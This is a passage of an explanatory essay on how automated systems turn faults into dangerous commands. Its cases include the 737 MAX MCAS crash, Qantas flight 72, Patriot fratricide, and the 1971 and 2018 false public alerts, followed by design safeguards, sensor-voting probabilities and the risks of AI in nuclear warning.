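| By 05:43:11 | | Crew restore electric trim and make two brief nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS trims nose down for 5 seconds | | 1.0 |
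| 05:43:44 | Recorders stop | | |

The crew found the right switches 38 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabiliser, which was quick given that they seemed to face several separate problems. Most of these came from one broken vane. Its bad reading had corrupted the captain's airspeed and altitude, set off the stick shaker, and caused the autopilot to pitch down towards a false minimum speed. It also led the flight management computer to stop sending valid commands to the automatic throttle, with no explicit alert. Later the overspeed warning correctly sounded while the stick shaker was still indicating that the aircraft was too slow.

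The switches stopped MCAS, but they also disconnected the electric trim that the pilots needed to undo what MCAS had done. With the stabiliser stuck at 2.3, the crew had to pull with an average force of 94 lb to hold the nose up, and the speed rose past the aircraft's limit of 340 knots. The first officer tried to trim manually but could not, probably because the air pressing on the stabiliser had made the trim wheel too hard to turn. After two and a half minutes, the captain said their pull was "not enough", and the crew apparently turned the electric trim back on. MCAS then gave its last command, and within 3.5 seconds the nose dropped from slightly above level to nearly 8 degrees below it. The crash killed all 157 people on board.

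Investigators still disagree about the pilots' part in the 737 Max crash in Ethiopia. Ethiopian investigators blamed only Boeing in their final report, which American and French investigators sharply criticized, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The NTSB also objected that the report left out evidence that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane.

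As critics say, the aircraft would have been much easier to hold if the captain had trimmed nose up for longer before the crew used the cut-out switches, and less engine power would have kept the speed down. But Boeing's design depended on two people doing all this in well under a minute, with the column shaking and contradictory alarms sounding. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* found that Boeing had also rejected the idea of a light to indicate MCAS.

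### What Boeing changed

In 2019 Boeing described a redesign in which MCAS would operate only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and could never move the stabiliser further than the pilot could counteract with the control column. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* adds that if the sensors disagree, the aircraft now switches off MCAS along with the rest of the speed trim system. The aircraft compares the readings after the flight control computers have processed them, so the check also catches errors made inside the computers. The FAA cleared the MAX to return to service in November 2020.

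A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. Boeing could accept this because pilots can safely fly the aircraft with MCAS switched off. A missile warning system cannot safely switch itself off when its sensors disagree.

### Three units on Qantas flight 72

The Airbus A330 has three units that supply flight data, but a single bad one can still endanger the aircraft. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one unit began sending brief, wildly wrong values, or spikes. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reported in *In-flight upset* (2011) that the unit had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. Investigators never established what triggered this.

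For most measurements, the A330's flight control computers used the middle of the three values, which one bad unit cannot shift very far. Airbus made an exception for the angle of attack. Sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft slipped sideways, both could be wrong in the same way and outvote a correct sensor 1 on the left. To avoid this common-cause error, Airbus had the computers average sensors 1 and 2, and added three rules to deal with faults:

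- If sensor 1 or 2 strayed too far from the middle value, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
- If a sensor stayed wrong for more than one second, the computers rejected its unit for the rest of the flight.
- When the 1.2 seconds were over, the computers accepted the next average without checking for a spike or limiting how far the value could jump.

The last rule is unsafe if a sensor produces two short spikes and the second is present 1.2 seconds after the first began. The designers presumably thought the rule was safe because a sensor with a lasting fault would already have failed the one-second test by then, and a single short spike would be over. The ATSB reconstructed how two spikes probably caused the first dive.

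| Seconds after the first spike began | Sensor 1 | What the computers did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.6° | Held the last good value, 2.3° |
| Less than 1 | Back to normal | Did not reject the unit, because the spike was too short |
| 1.2 | 50.6° again | Accepted the new average |
| 1.2 to about 1.6 | 50.6° | Commanded the nose down |
| After about 1.6 | Back to normal | Let the false value fall only gradually |

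The new average was

(50.6 + 2.3) ÷ 2 ≈ 26 degrees,

which would mean that the aircraft was about to stall. Two protective functions responded together, one with 4 degrees of nose-down elevator and the other with 6. The limit on sudden changes, which should have blocked the false value on its way up, did not apply at that moment. It did apply on the way down, so it prolonged the error.

The captain pulled back on his sidestick immediately, but in the simulations his inputs could have had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. The dive threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. Less than three minutes later the plane dived again, more gently, and the pilots could not control its pitch for about 2.8 seconds.

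The spare computers did not help, because they all used the same rules. After the first dive, a monitoring function switched control of the elevators from computer 1 to computer 2, which was in control when the aircraft dived again. Each computer had two channels that checked each other. Separate teams had written the software for these channels, but both had correctly implemented the same flawed specification. Redundancy can protect against a bad sensor only if the rule for choosing between sensors is sound.

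Nobody could have stopped either dive once it had begun. The passengers and crew survived because the commands were brief and the aircraft was high. Airbus had also restricted the protective functions near the ground. In simulations of the same fault just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet of height even if the pilots did nothing.

The crew had a better opportunity to act in the two minutes before the first dive. They were already getting false stall and overspeed warnings, and the captain had sensibly stopped relying on his own display. But nothing suggested that the bad data could move the elevators. At least 60 passengers were seated with their belts unfastened, so switching on the seat-belt sign would probably have prevented many injuries, but the crew had no obvious reason to do it.

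This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours, and the ATSB judged that the design met the certification standard for a fault of this severity. Airbus had missed the gap in its peer reviews, safety assessment and simulations, partly because nobody had considered what frequent spikes from one unit might do. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

A Patriot battery uses radar to find aircraft and missiles and fires interceptors at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down a British and an American fighter in separate incidents, killing three crew members, Fox News reported. Defense Science Board (2005), a summary of a classified study by a Pentagon advisory panel, says the system misidentified one aircraft as a tactical ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The summary does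 not say which aircraft was identified as which missile, or how many seconds the Patriot crews had to respond.

The batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. A fighter flying towards a battery may look much like a missile aimed at it, so the system relied on coded radio signals to identify friendly aircraft. These signals "performed very poorly", as they had in many training exercises. A missing reply could mean an enemy, or a friendly aircraft whose equipment had failed.

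Once the software had wrongly classified an aircraft, little prevented the battery from firing. The operating procedure was "largely automatic", and crews had learned in training to trust the software. It is unclear from the public summary whether a person approved each launch or only failed to stop it. Operators who wanted to question the classification had little information to check it against, because the batteries had poor links to other radars and sometimes a weak connection even to their own battalion headquarters.

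The Patriot crews had trained for heavy missile attacks, in which a crew that stopped to question each target would be overwhelmed. In Iraq, they faced only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The software made a fatal mistake on only about one sortie in 20,000. Yet two of the eleven targets that the summary describes Patriots firing at were friendly, or nearly one in five. When real targets are this rare, a very low error rate is not enough, and the same is true of warnings of nuclear attack.

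Unlike NORAD's staff, who expected most warnings to be harmless, Patriot crews had learned to assume that warnings were real. This left them vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, although in these cases they may have had very little contrary evidence.

The Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and SpaceNews summed up its finding as too much autonomy. That seems fair, but more control would achieve little without better information. The Board also wanted to fix the identification signals, improve the links between systems and set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it, but no automatic launch procedure was to blame.

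Automation also had benefits. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Board counted eight of these engagements as certain successes and one as a probable success. A slower procedure might have saved the three airmen, but it might also have let a missile through.

### Giving permission and using a veto

The nuclear cases ended better partly because of what happened when people hesitated.

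| Case | If nobody intervened | Time available | Could people undo the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian 302 | MCAS kept pushing the nose down | 3 minutes 44 seconds from its first command until the recorders stopped | Only partly, because stopping MCAS also cut off the electric trim |
| Qantas 72 | The command ended by itself | None during the command | Yes, but people were already hurt |
| Patriot | The battery probably fired | Not published | No |
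| SAC, 3 June 1980 | Crews waited with engines running | Several minutes | Yes, crews shut down their engines |
| Serpukhov-15, 1983 | The alarm went up the chain, but nobody launched | Several minutes until radars could check | There was no launch to undo |

A nuclear launch needed leaders' permission, so nothing irreversible happened while they were confused or slow to decide. The MAX's pilots only had a veto, so the stabiliser kept moving while they worked out what was wrong. The difference was smaller for SAC's duty officer, who had little choice about alerting the bombers but could reverse the alert.

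The people who dismissed the nuclear alarms also had better evidence, such as the direct sensor displays in 1980. The MAX had a second, correct sensor, but MCAS did not use it, and the Lion Air pilots got no alert that the two disagreed. The Patriot crews often worked nearly alone.

More time would have helped in all three systems. In Barrett and colleagues' model of nuclear false alarms, staff take 3.5 minutes on average to resolve one. If people were equally slow with other machines, then about 95 percent of the time a ten-second veto would run out before they found the mistake. This is only a rough guide, because pilots and warning officers do very different jobs, and a pilot can react to a dive without knowing its cause. But it suggests that a veto may not help much when people have only seconds to use it.

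Accident reports concentrate on failures, so these cases cannot show that software does worse than people overall. They also do not show that a president would do as well as NORAD's staff did. The submarine attack in the Pentagon's 1981 study would have left 3.5 minutes, slightly less than the Ethiopian crew had. That crew identified the right switches in 38 seconds and still could not recover. Under the pre-set launch responses that the Office of Technology Assessment once listed, the president too would have only a veto.

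## How can an alarm network be designed so that a fault does not become an order?

Engineers cannot prevent every fault in a network of sensors, computers and telephone lines, but they can often decide in advance what a fault will trigger. A broken wire can set off the attack alarm, or it can light a lamp marked "line fault". Several false alarms since 1960 became dangerous where a fairly cheap change would have made the system report a fault instead of an attack. Every such change has a drawback, though. Most add delay, and some make it more likely that a real attack goes unanswered.

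### Keeping alarms, orders and tests apart

The signals for an alarm, a command and a line test should differ enough that no single fault can turn one into another. If the popular account of Volk Field is right, one misplaced connection made a sabotage alarm sound the take-off klaxon. Separate circuits, with plugs that fit only the right socket, would have made that mistake much harder to make.

NORAD's line test of 1980 had the same weakness in digital form, since one wrong digit made it a report of missiles. The Hamming distance between two messages is the number of bits that must change to turn one into the other. The distance between "0 missiles" and "2 missiles" was one, because 0000 and 0010 differ in a single place. Suppose that every real warning instead begins with a code that differs from the line test's code in eight places. If noise flips each bit independently one time in a thousand,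 it will make all eight changes only once in 10²⁴. A stuck bit could still garble a message, but it could no longer turn a test into a warning. A machine that writes the entire wrong code still could, so the sender also needs an alarm that sounds whenever a real warning goes out, like the one NORAD added that year.

The same separation can apply to people. Hart and Goldwater wanted one command to judge whether the country was under attack and another to respond, because both jobs would come at a moment of extreme pressure. They found nobody who disagreed, though they admitted the question had received little or no formal study.

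Test data need the strictest separation, as became clear in 1979 when a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live screens. Brown's first remedy was a rule about connecting the test computer, which worked only while people followed it. A separate building with no cable to the live system is safe whoever is on duty. NORAD's off-site test centre began partial operation on 29 September 1980, less than four months after the June alarms.

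The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes what can happen without that kind of barrier. While some US Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles, one pilot carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft in front and trying to fire a dummy missile. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position instead. Apparently nobody knew it could do this. No component failed. A more careful briefing might have helped, but the only sure protection would have been to do the test on an aircraft with no live missiles.

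### Checking the whole path

After every installation or repair, somebody has to send a harmless, clearly labelled signal down the real path to check the live wiring, which a separate test computer cannot do. Such a test would have exposed a crossed wire at Volk Field. A person at every receiving base should write down what sounded, even at bases where nothing should have. A network with three kinds of signal and ten receiving sites has only 30 combinations to check.

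Comparing wires with drawings is a useful addition to testing but a poor substitute for it. When the Air Force checked more than 400 of NORAD's circuits in 1980, it had to correct the documents as well as the wiring, so a wire could have matched its drawing and still been wrong. A test also needs a known correct reading to compare against. Mechanics tested the replacement sensor on the Lion Air 737 MAX, and it passed despite an error of 21 degrees.

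The sender should be able to see what the receivers see. The display that NORAD installed after the alarms of June 1980 showed only what left Cheyenne Mountain, so it would not have revealed a fault further along the line. A stronger safeguard is for the receiving equipment to send each message back automatically, with an alarm at both ends if the returned copy differs from the original.

Backup paths should share no component. After SAC lost contact with BMEWS in 1961, engineers rerouted the lines, and Fryklund reported that they no longer ran together at any point. A shared power supply is easy to overlook. Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner with a system for clearing smoke if a battery malfunctioned. When a battery did malfunction in 2013, it also shut down the unit that powered the smoke system, so the system's valves could not move.

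The display should show "unknown" when a line goes dead, because either an attack or a broken relay could cause the silence. If filler messages normally arrive every few seconds, the display can switch to "unknown" after several are missed and show when the last good one arrived. The officer then needs written instructions on which other route to try. Silence may still justify a reversible step, such as Power's order to taxi the bombers in 1961, but it should never be enough to justify an irreversible one.

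### Two sensors or three?

Let *f* be the chance that one sensor gives a false alarm on a given occasion, and *m* the chance that it misses a real attack. Suppose the sensors fail independently and both chances are small.

If two sensors err independently, each has some probability *f* of raising a false alarm and *m* of missing an attack. When either sensor can trigger the alarm, the probability of a false alarm is 1 − (1 − *f*)², or about 2*f* for small *f*, and the network misses an attack only if both sensors miss it, which has probability *m*². When both sensors must agree, the probability of a false alarm falls to *f*², but the probability of a miss rises to about 2*m*.

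With three sensors and a rule that any two must agree, there are three pairs that could go wrong together. The exact probability of a false alarm is

3*f*²(1 − *f*) + *f*³ = 3*f*² − 2*f*³,

or about 3*f*². By the same reasoning, the probability of a miss is about 3*m*². Here are the results when each sensor makes each kind of error 1 percent of the time:

| Rule | False alarm | Missed attack |
|---|---|---|
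| One sensor alone | 1% | 1% |
| One of two | about 2% | 0.01% |
| Two of two | 0.01% | about 2% |
| Two of three | about 0.03% | about 0.03% |

Two of three is the only rule here that reduces both false alarms and misses, each by a factor of more than 30. Dual phenomenology, the American rule, is two of two, so it has a very low rate of false alarms but twice as many misses as a single sensor.

Now let a fraction *β* of each sensor's false alarms come from a cause that affects all of them at once, such as a shared processor. Under two of three, the chance of a false alarm becomes roughly

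*βf* + 3[(1 − *β*)*f*]².

If *β* is 10 percent, the chance of a false alarm under two of three is 0.001 + 3 × 0.009², or about 0.12 percent, four times the figure for independent sensors. The figure for two of two increases more, rising elevenfold to about 0.11 percent. Requiring all three sensors to agree would give one false alarm in a million if they were independent, but gives one in a thousand here. No rule based on agreement can reduce the chance below *βf*, however many sensors it uses.

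In a network that judges a thousand unusual signals a year, a two-of-three rule would let through about one false alarm every three years if the sensors failed independently, and more than one a year with the shared cause included. At these error rates, the shared cause produces more false alarms than everything else combined once *β* passes about 3 percent. An engineer with money for a fourth sensor would often do better to spend it on finding what the first three have in common.

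The device that counts the sensors' votes is itself a shared component. In June 1980, the chip that failed was downstream of NORAD's analysis, so voting among the sensors could not have caught the fault.

Estimating *β* from a circuit diagram is hard because the shared causes that matter are usually ones that nobody noticed when drawing it. The best evidence is a log of every false signal and the channels it reached. NORAD kept no such log for computer and communications faults before June 1980. The log should also include signals that vanish within seconds, because the fault that sent crews to their bombers had caused a brief false display six days earlier, on 28 May 1980. It should also record what people did to stop the fault, which the Lion Air crew from Denpasar left out of their report.

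### Two public alerts and the search for a way to cancel them

The National Warning Center, inside Cheyenne Mountain, tested the Emergency Broadcast System every Saturday. The system let the president take over the country's radio and television stations in an emergency. On 20 February 1971, stations received a real activation order instead of the test. According to *For 40 Minutes in 1971, It Seemed the End Was Near* (Blakemore, 2017), the order told them in the president's name to stop normal broadcasting and included "hatefulness", the correct code word for a real emergency that day. Daily Kos' *On This Date in 1971 America Braced for a Nuclear Attack* puts the number of stations at 5,000 radio and 800 television.

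The Office of Civil Defense explained that an operator had put in the wrong tape. The code word could not reveal the mistake because it confirmed only that the message came from the Warning Center, not that anyone there had meant to send it.

When the staff realised the mistake, they could not find the different code word needed to stop the broadcasts. Six attempts to cancel failed, and the right word, "impish", went out more than 40 minutes after the first message. Hoffbeck (2020) reports that North Dakota's listeners waited 18 minutes, so some stations may have learned of the mistake by other means.

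The stations' response was almost as worrying as the error, because in a real attack many people would have heard no warning. Some stations made the announcement and went off the air as instructed, some went off without announcing anything, and others did not notice the order until after it was cancelled.

President Nixon ordered an investigation. Hoffbeck reports that investigators told the centre to move the real tape from beside the test tape to a desk drawer five feet from the transmitter. The move made it less likely that someone would pick up the wrong tape by mistake, but the same machine would still have sent either tape.

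A manual that took effect in March 1974, which Cronin (1976) filed with *Documents Requested on the Emergency Broadcast System*, set out much better barriers. The activation tape stopped automatically partway through, solely so that a person could check it, and stopped again for the operator to insert the date, time and code word. While it ran, the operator had to telephone the news agencies Associated Press and United Press International on a separate network, and they waited for his confirmation before passing the order to their subscribers. An operator who had picked up the wrong tape would have had several chances to notice. Receivers pressed a key to acknowledge the message, and the sender's machine polled them automatically.

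The manual also put the words for starting and stopping on the same daily list, and staff practised both in a closed-circuit test at least once every three months. But ending an activation required a presidential decision, just as starting one did. That makes sense in a real emergency, but someone who activates the system by mistake should be able to stop it at once, with a second person's agreement.

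On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones and broadcasters across the state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) sets out the early findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator. The Hawaii agency had been running many unannounced missile drills. That morning the outgoing supervisor decided to hold one during the change of shift, but the incoming supervisor misunderstood which shift it was for and was not in place to oversee it.

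At 8.05 the outgoing supervisor telephoned the watch room, pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also contained the sentence "this is not a drill", which belonged in the script for a real alert. One of the three warning officers who heard it chose the live alert from a menu that mixed live and test messages, then clicked "yes" at the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", which was the same for a test. A minute later that officer's own phone sounded, the first sign in the room that the public had received the warning.

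The officer later wrote that they had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise", and had thought the threat was real. The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so it could not judge whether this was true. Which safeguard would have worked depends on what the officer believed. A separate screen for tests would probably have stopped someone who meant to send a test, but not someone who believed a missile was coming and intended to send a real alert. Requiring a second officer's approval covers both cases, at least when the two people can disagree, and the other officers in the room had understood that it was an exercise.

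The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction over the same systems that had carried the alert, and very little of that time was spent on technical work. Within three minutes of the alert, it had told the governor and Pacific Command that there was no missile. At 8.12 it cancelled the alert, but this only stopped equipment from repeating it and sent no all-clear to people who had already seen it. A notice went up on social media at 8.20. The governor did not know his Twitter password, so he could not pass the notice on until 8.24. Staff did not meet to discuss a correction until 8.27. They then telephoned the federal emergency agency to ask which type of message to use. Once they got through, they settled the question in 45 seconds. The correction went out at 8.45.

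Wiley blamed human error and inadequate safeguards, and thought the most important gap was that one person could send such an alert alone. The agency had never anticipated a false alert, so it had no procedure for correcting one. Afterwards it required two officers to approve every alert and test, and it prepared a correction message to send if another false alert went out.

The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, published that April, concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the alert and the delay. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* reports about a dozen recommendations for preventing similar errors elsewhere. The conclusion about the delay is hard to dispute, because a prepared message and a practised procedure would have saved most of the 38 minutes.

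### Bombers that turn back and weapons that stay locked

A cancellation works only if it reaches everyone who received the order. Commanders can avoid this problem by having forces stop unless they receive a further order. Under positive control, which SAC used for its bombers, crews who took off on a warning flew towards a set point and turned back there unless they were ordered to proceed. A crew whose radio failed would therefore turn back, rather than miss a recall and fly on.

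Positive control relies on the crew, whereas a permissive action link is a coded lock on the weapon itself that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, first to weapons in Europe, where American bombs were sometimes on allied aircraft and within reach of allied troops.

| What goes wrong | Positive control | Permissive action link |
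|---|---|---|
| A false order sends a bomber into the air | The crew turn back | The weapon stays locked |
| The radio fails in flight | The crew turn back | The weapon stays locked |
| A crew decide to attack without orders | No protection | They cannot arm the weapon |
| The aircraft crashes | No protection | The conventional explosives can still go off |
| The other side sees the bombers and prepares for war | No protection | No protection |
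| The president believes a false warning | No protection | No protection |

In the last case, the president himself would have the further order and the code sent. Both safeguards stop subordinates from starting a war without him, but neither checks whether he has good reason to start one.

Missiles cannot be recalled once fired, so any pause has to come before launch, as it did with the Soviet preliminary command.

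Much depends on where the codes are kept. If the crew carry them, the lock protects against thieves but not against the crew. If only the capital has them, one strike there could leave every weapon useless. At Duluth, a lock on the fighters' nuclear rockets would have greatly reduced the danger of a mistaken take-off, but a pilot with Soviet bombers in sight would have needed the code within minutes, over a radio the enemy was probably jamming.

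Before take-off, the steps that people can easily undo should likewise come first, and each step should lapse unless somebody renews it. If the Pacific Command's airborne command post had needed a fresh order to take off in June 1980, it would probably have stayed on the ground.

### A method for finding the gaps

These rules come from past accidents. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such problems while a system is still being designed. Older methods usually split a system into parts, estimate how often each part fails, and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas argue that these methods miss accidents in which every part works as specified.

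The Mars Polar Lander is a good example for alarm networks of how a false signal can become a command. The spacecraft had sensors in its legs to detect touchdown, and its software had to switch off the descent engines as soon as it landed. Engineers knew that the legs would produce false signals as they unfolded, but nobody put this in the software's requirements. The software switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, describes the case as a faulty control loop. The leg vibrations produced a touchdown signal, so the software registered a landing and issued the command that would have been correct after a real one.

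Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, lists four steps. For the fighters at Volk Field, they would go roughly like this:

1. Name the losses to prevent, such as a nuclear weapon used or lost by mistake, and fighters destroyed on the ground.
2. Draw who controls what, from the controllers at Duluth through the klaxon to the pilots, and how information comes back.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe. A take-off order is unsafe if it comes without an attack, fails to come during one, comes too late, or ends too soon.
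4. Work out how each of these could happen, including through false beliefs and parts that work perfectly.

The third step makes the method useful here because the analyst must consider missed attacks as well as false alarms from the start. An analyst who considered only false alarms could prevent them by disconnecting the klaxon, which would also silence warnings of a real attack.

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. That claim deserves some caution because they are judging their own method. The fourth step still depends on the analyst's imagination. Thomas wanted a more formal version partly because newcomers could get stuck and reviewers needed a way to find gaps. STPA gives no probabilities, so it can show that a second sensor might miss an attack but not how often. The voting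 formulas are still needed for that.

### Rewiring Duluth

Suppose engineers had redesigned the link between Duluth and Volk Field in 1962. In their design, the sabotage alarm has its own circuit, which ends at a bell in the guardroom. The klaxon has its own circuit too, and sounds only when it receives a coded signal. Both circuits carry a constant quiet tone, so a break in either one shows up as "unknown". When the klaxon sounds, crews go to their cockpits and start their engines, but they may not taxi until a controller reads out a code over a separate voice line. If no code comes within ten minutes, they shut the engines down.

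The middle column of the table assumes the popular account of the wiring.

| Fault | Under the old wiring | Under the new design |
|---|---|---|
| A guard takes a bear for a saboteur | The klaxon sounds and crews prepare to take off | Guards at other bases watch their fences |
| An installer connects the sabotage line to the klaxon | Nobody notices until the first alarm | The klaxon stays silent without its code, and the end-to-end test shows that the guardroom bell is not working |
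| A short circuit sends a pulse down the line | The klaxon may sound | The pulse has no code, so the klaxon stays silent |
| The line breaks | Alarms stop arriving and nobody knows | The display shows "unknown" and a guard telephones Duluth |
| Somebody at Duluth sounds the take-off signal by mistake | Crews take off unless somebody stops them | Crews start engines, hear no code and shut down |
| Crews do not recognise the sound | They may take off to be safe | They wait in their cockpits for the code |
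| The all-clear does not get through | An officer has to stop the aircraft in person | The aircraft stay where they are |
| A controller believes a false missile warning | The fighters take off | He reads out the code and the fighters take off |
| A real attack cuts the voice line | The fighters take off on the klaxon | The fighters may wait on the ground and be destroyed |

The accounts of 1962 variously blame bad wiring, an unidentified signal and the wrong horn. The new design stops all three before take-off.

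The check would have added very little time. At the pace inspectors had recorded at Duluth that August, a controller could have read out the code while pilots were still climbing into their planes. A check done during a reversible step often adds no delay until people become much faster at that step.

The failure in the last row is the main drawback of this design. A second voice line by a different route would make it less likely. The base commander could also have authority to send the fighters up without a code if he saw an explosion or lost every line, although crews could then again be taking off because the lines had gone silent. Locks on the weapons would make that risk easier to accept.

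### What the safeguards cost

Each additional check makes it more likely that a real warning will be blocked. If five checks each let a real warning through 99 percent of the time, independently of each other, the warning passes all five with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95 percent. With ten checks, the probability falls to about 90 percent, so about one real warning in ten would be blocked.

Designers often add a way to bypass the checks. The 1974 broadcasting manual allowed a White House communications officer, as a last resort, to telephone AT&T's test rooms in New York, Chicago or Denver, authenticate himself, and read out the activation order. In a war that had destroyed the normal network, this might have been the only method left. But it skipped the tape's built-in pause and the calls to the news agencies, so a mistake would have met fewer obstacles. A bypass needs at least one check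 of its own that still works when everything else has failed.

Delay is hardest to accept at the last step, the decision to launch. An attack with land-based missiles still leaves a few minutes to decide after radars confirm it. Missiles from a submarine close to shore may land before a second sensor confirms the attack and an authenticated order arrives. A government that adopts these rules is in practice deciding not to launch before the first explosions in such an attack, so it should build forces that can survive them.

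Safeguards can also block the right action. Aircraft use thrust reversers to slow down after landing, but deploying them in flight is dangerous, so software locks them until sensors show that the aircraft is on the ground. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev that landed in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012 and touched down so softly that the switches measuring the weight on its wheels did not register the landing, so the reversers stayed locked. The pilots, who expected them to deploy as usual, applied high engine power to stop sooner, and the aircraft accelerated into a highway embankment. They might have stopped in time if they had known that the lock was still on. Similarly, fighter crews waiting for a voice code would need to know whether the line is working but silent or has failed.

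## What changes when AI interprets the warning?

Computers have interpreted radar echoes and infrared flashes since the first missile warning systems, and in 1983 one of them mistook sunlight for five missiles. Those computers followed rules written by engineers. With machine learning, the method behind most current artificial intelligence (AI), a program works out its own rules from large numbers of examples. Such a program may well make fewer mistakes than the older software, but an officer will find it harder to tell when it has made one, or why.

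### What governments have disclosed

Governments have disclosed very little about AI in nuclear warning. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (War on the Rocks, 2024) reports that General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, spoke of AI's potential to automate data collection, streamline processing and speed up sharing with allies. The article describes much of the debate about AI's nuclear risks as speculative.

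The use of AI in nuclear systems appears to be growing. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* cites Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who wrote in February 2026 that the US and China seemed to be integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former US officials discussed where AI is starting to "creep into" nuclear command and early warning. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* lists specific American uses, such as defending nuclear facilities against cyberattacks and modelling conflicts, but gives no source for them. None of these uses involves judging whether a missile is real.

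Conventional targeting is much better documented. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help US forces find targets. With Maven, a twenty-person cell in an Army corps performed about as well as a cell of more than 2,000 people had in the Iraq war.

| Task | What is on the public record | What is still conjecture |
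|---|---|---|
| Classifying sensor signals | Analysts think AI is well suited to it | That a learned classifier already judges missile launches |
| Combining data | Cotton named faster collection and processing as possible uses | That one AI system merges satellite and radar warnings |
| Advising commanders | US forces use AI in conventional targeting | That an AI system recommends nuclear options to a president |
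| Ordering a launch | The United States and China have affirmed human control | That any government has given the decision to a machine |

### From the sensor to the screen

A learned classifier is most reliable on signals like those in its training examples. Nobody has recordings of a mass nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train it on test launches and simulations. It might then miss a real attack that differed from the simulations, and it would easily mistake a stray simulation for an attack because the signals would closely match its training data. If NORAD had used such a classifier in November 1979, when test data reached the live screens, it might have assigned a very high probability to an attack.

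The score that comes with each classification can mislead too. A neural network, the usual kind of learned classifier, typically gives a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. Engineers call the score calibrated if, among all the signals that get 0.99, about 99 percent really are missiles. But a score that is calibrated on the training examples can be badly wrong in service, because attacks are far rarer there. If missiles and harmless signals each look the same in both settings, the correction is

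odds in service = odds implied by the score × (odds of an attack in service ÷ odds of an attack in the training examples).

A score of 0.99 implies odds of 99 to 1 that a signal is an attack. Suppose half of the training examples were attacks, but only one in a million signals in actual use is. The corrected odds are 99 × 0.000001, so the chance of an attack is about 1 in 10,000. An officer who believed a "99 percent" on the screen would overestimate the chance by a factor of nearly 10,000. Engineers can build in this correction if they know how common attacks are, but for nuclear attacks they can only guess. The correction also no longer applies if an unfamiliar kind of glare appears.

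AI could also weaken the rule that two kinds of sensor must agree. A satellite and a radar still rely on different physics, but a contractor might build both classifiers on the same underlying model or train both on the same simulated attacks. Both could then make the same errors in identifying an attack, a common-cause failure in the software that a wiring diagram would not reveal.

When an AI system combines the data, its estimate may already account for the political situation, so the officer needs to know what went into the estimate to avoid counting a crisis twice. In the earlier worked example, a single display of a mass raid meant about an 11 percent chance of attack during a crisis. Suppose the system shows the officer only that 11 percent. If he assumes it applies to a calm period and adjusts for the crisis himself, he multiplies the odds by another thousand and ends up at about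 99 percent.

Deliberate deception is a more serious problem for learned classifiers than for simple thresholds. Researchers have repeatedly fooled image classifiers with changes too small for a person to notice. A country planning a first strike would want to make its missiles look like background, while a third party hoping to start a war might want to make background look like missiles. Either would need to know a lot about the classifier and present false signals to a military sensor, which is probably much harder than fooling a program in a laboratory.

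The biggest difference may be that an output is harder to trace back to a sensor. In June 1980, engineers traced the false missiles to one machine within days because they knew what each machine was supposed to do to a message. A neural network's output depends on a very large number of learned values, no single one of which means "missile". If the network also writes a summary for the officer, the summary may contain a claim that matches no sensor reading. The best protection is the old practice of keeping a display that comes directly from the sensors, without passing through the AI.

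### Time saved and time spent

The gains from AI could still be large. A good classifier might have correctly dismissed most of the 255 possible threats that NORAD's staff handled in 1983. It could learn the many ways sunlight reflects off clouds, which are hard to capture in handwritten rules. It could also compare every source in less than a second, which would have immediately exposed the false missile counts of June 1980, although a very simple program could have done the same.

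Faster checks matter most when missiles come from a submarine close to shore. In Barrett and colleagues' model, about 40 percent of false submarine alarms in a crisis are still unresolved at the 3.25-minute deadline. If AI halved the average time to resolve one, from 3.5 minutes to 1.75, the figure would fall to

e^(−3.25/1.75) ≈ 16 percent.

That is a big improvement, but it disappears if commanders also halve the time allowed in response. Experience with conventional weapons suggests that they might. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US military reportedly used Maven in its 2026 war with Iran to get information to commanders in minutes rather than hours or days, which helped it attack thousands of targets in a short period. Commanders seem to have used the saved time to strike faster. Nuclear warning is different, since nobody wants more false alarms, but a government that trusted its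 warning more could still be tempted to launch earlier.

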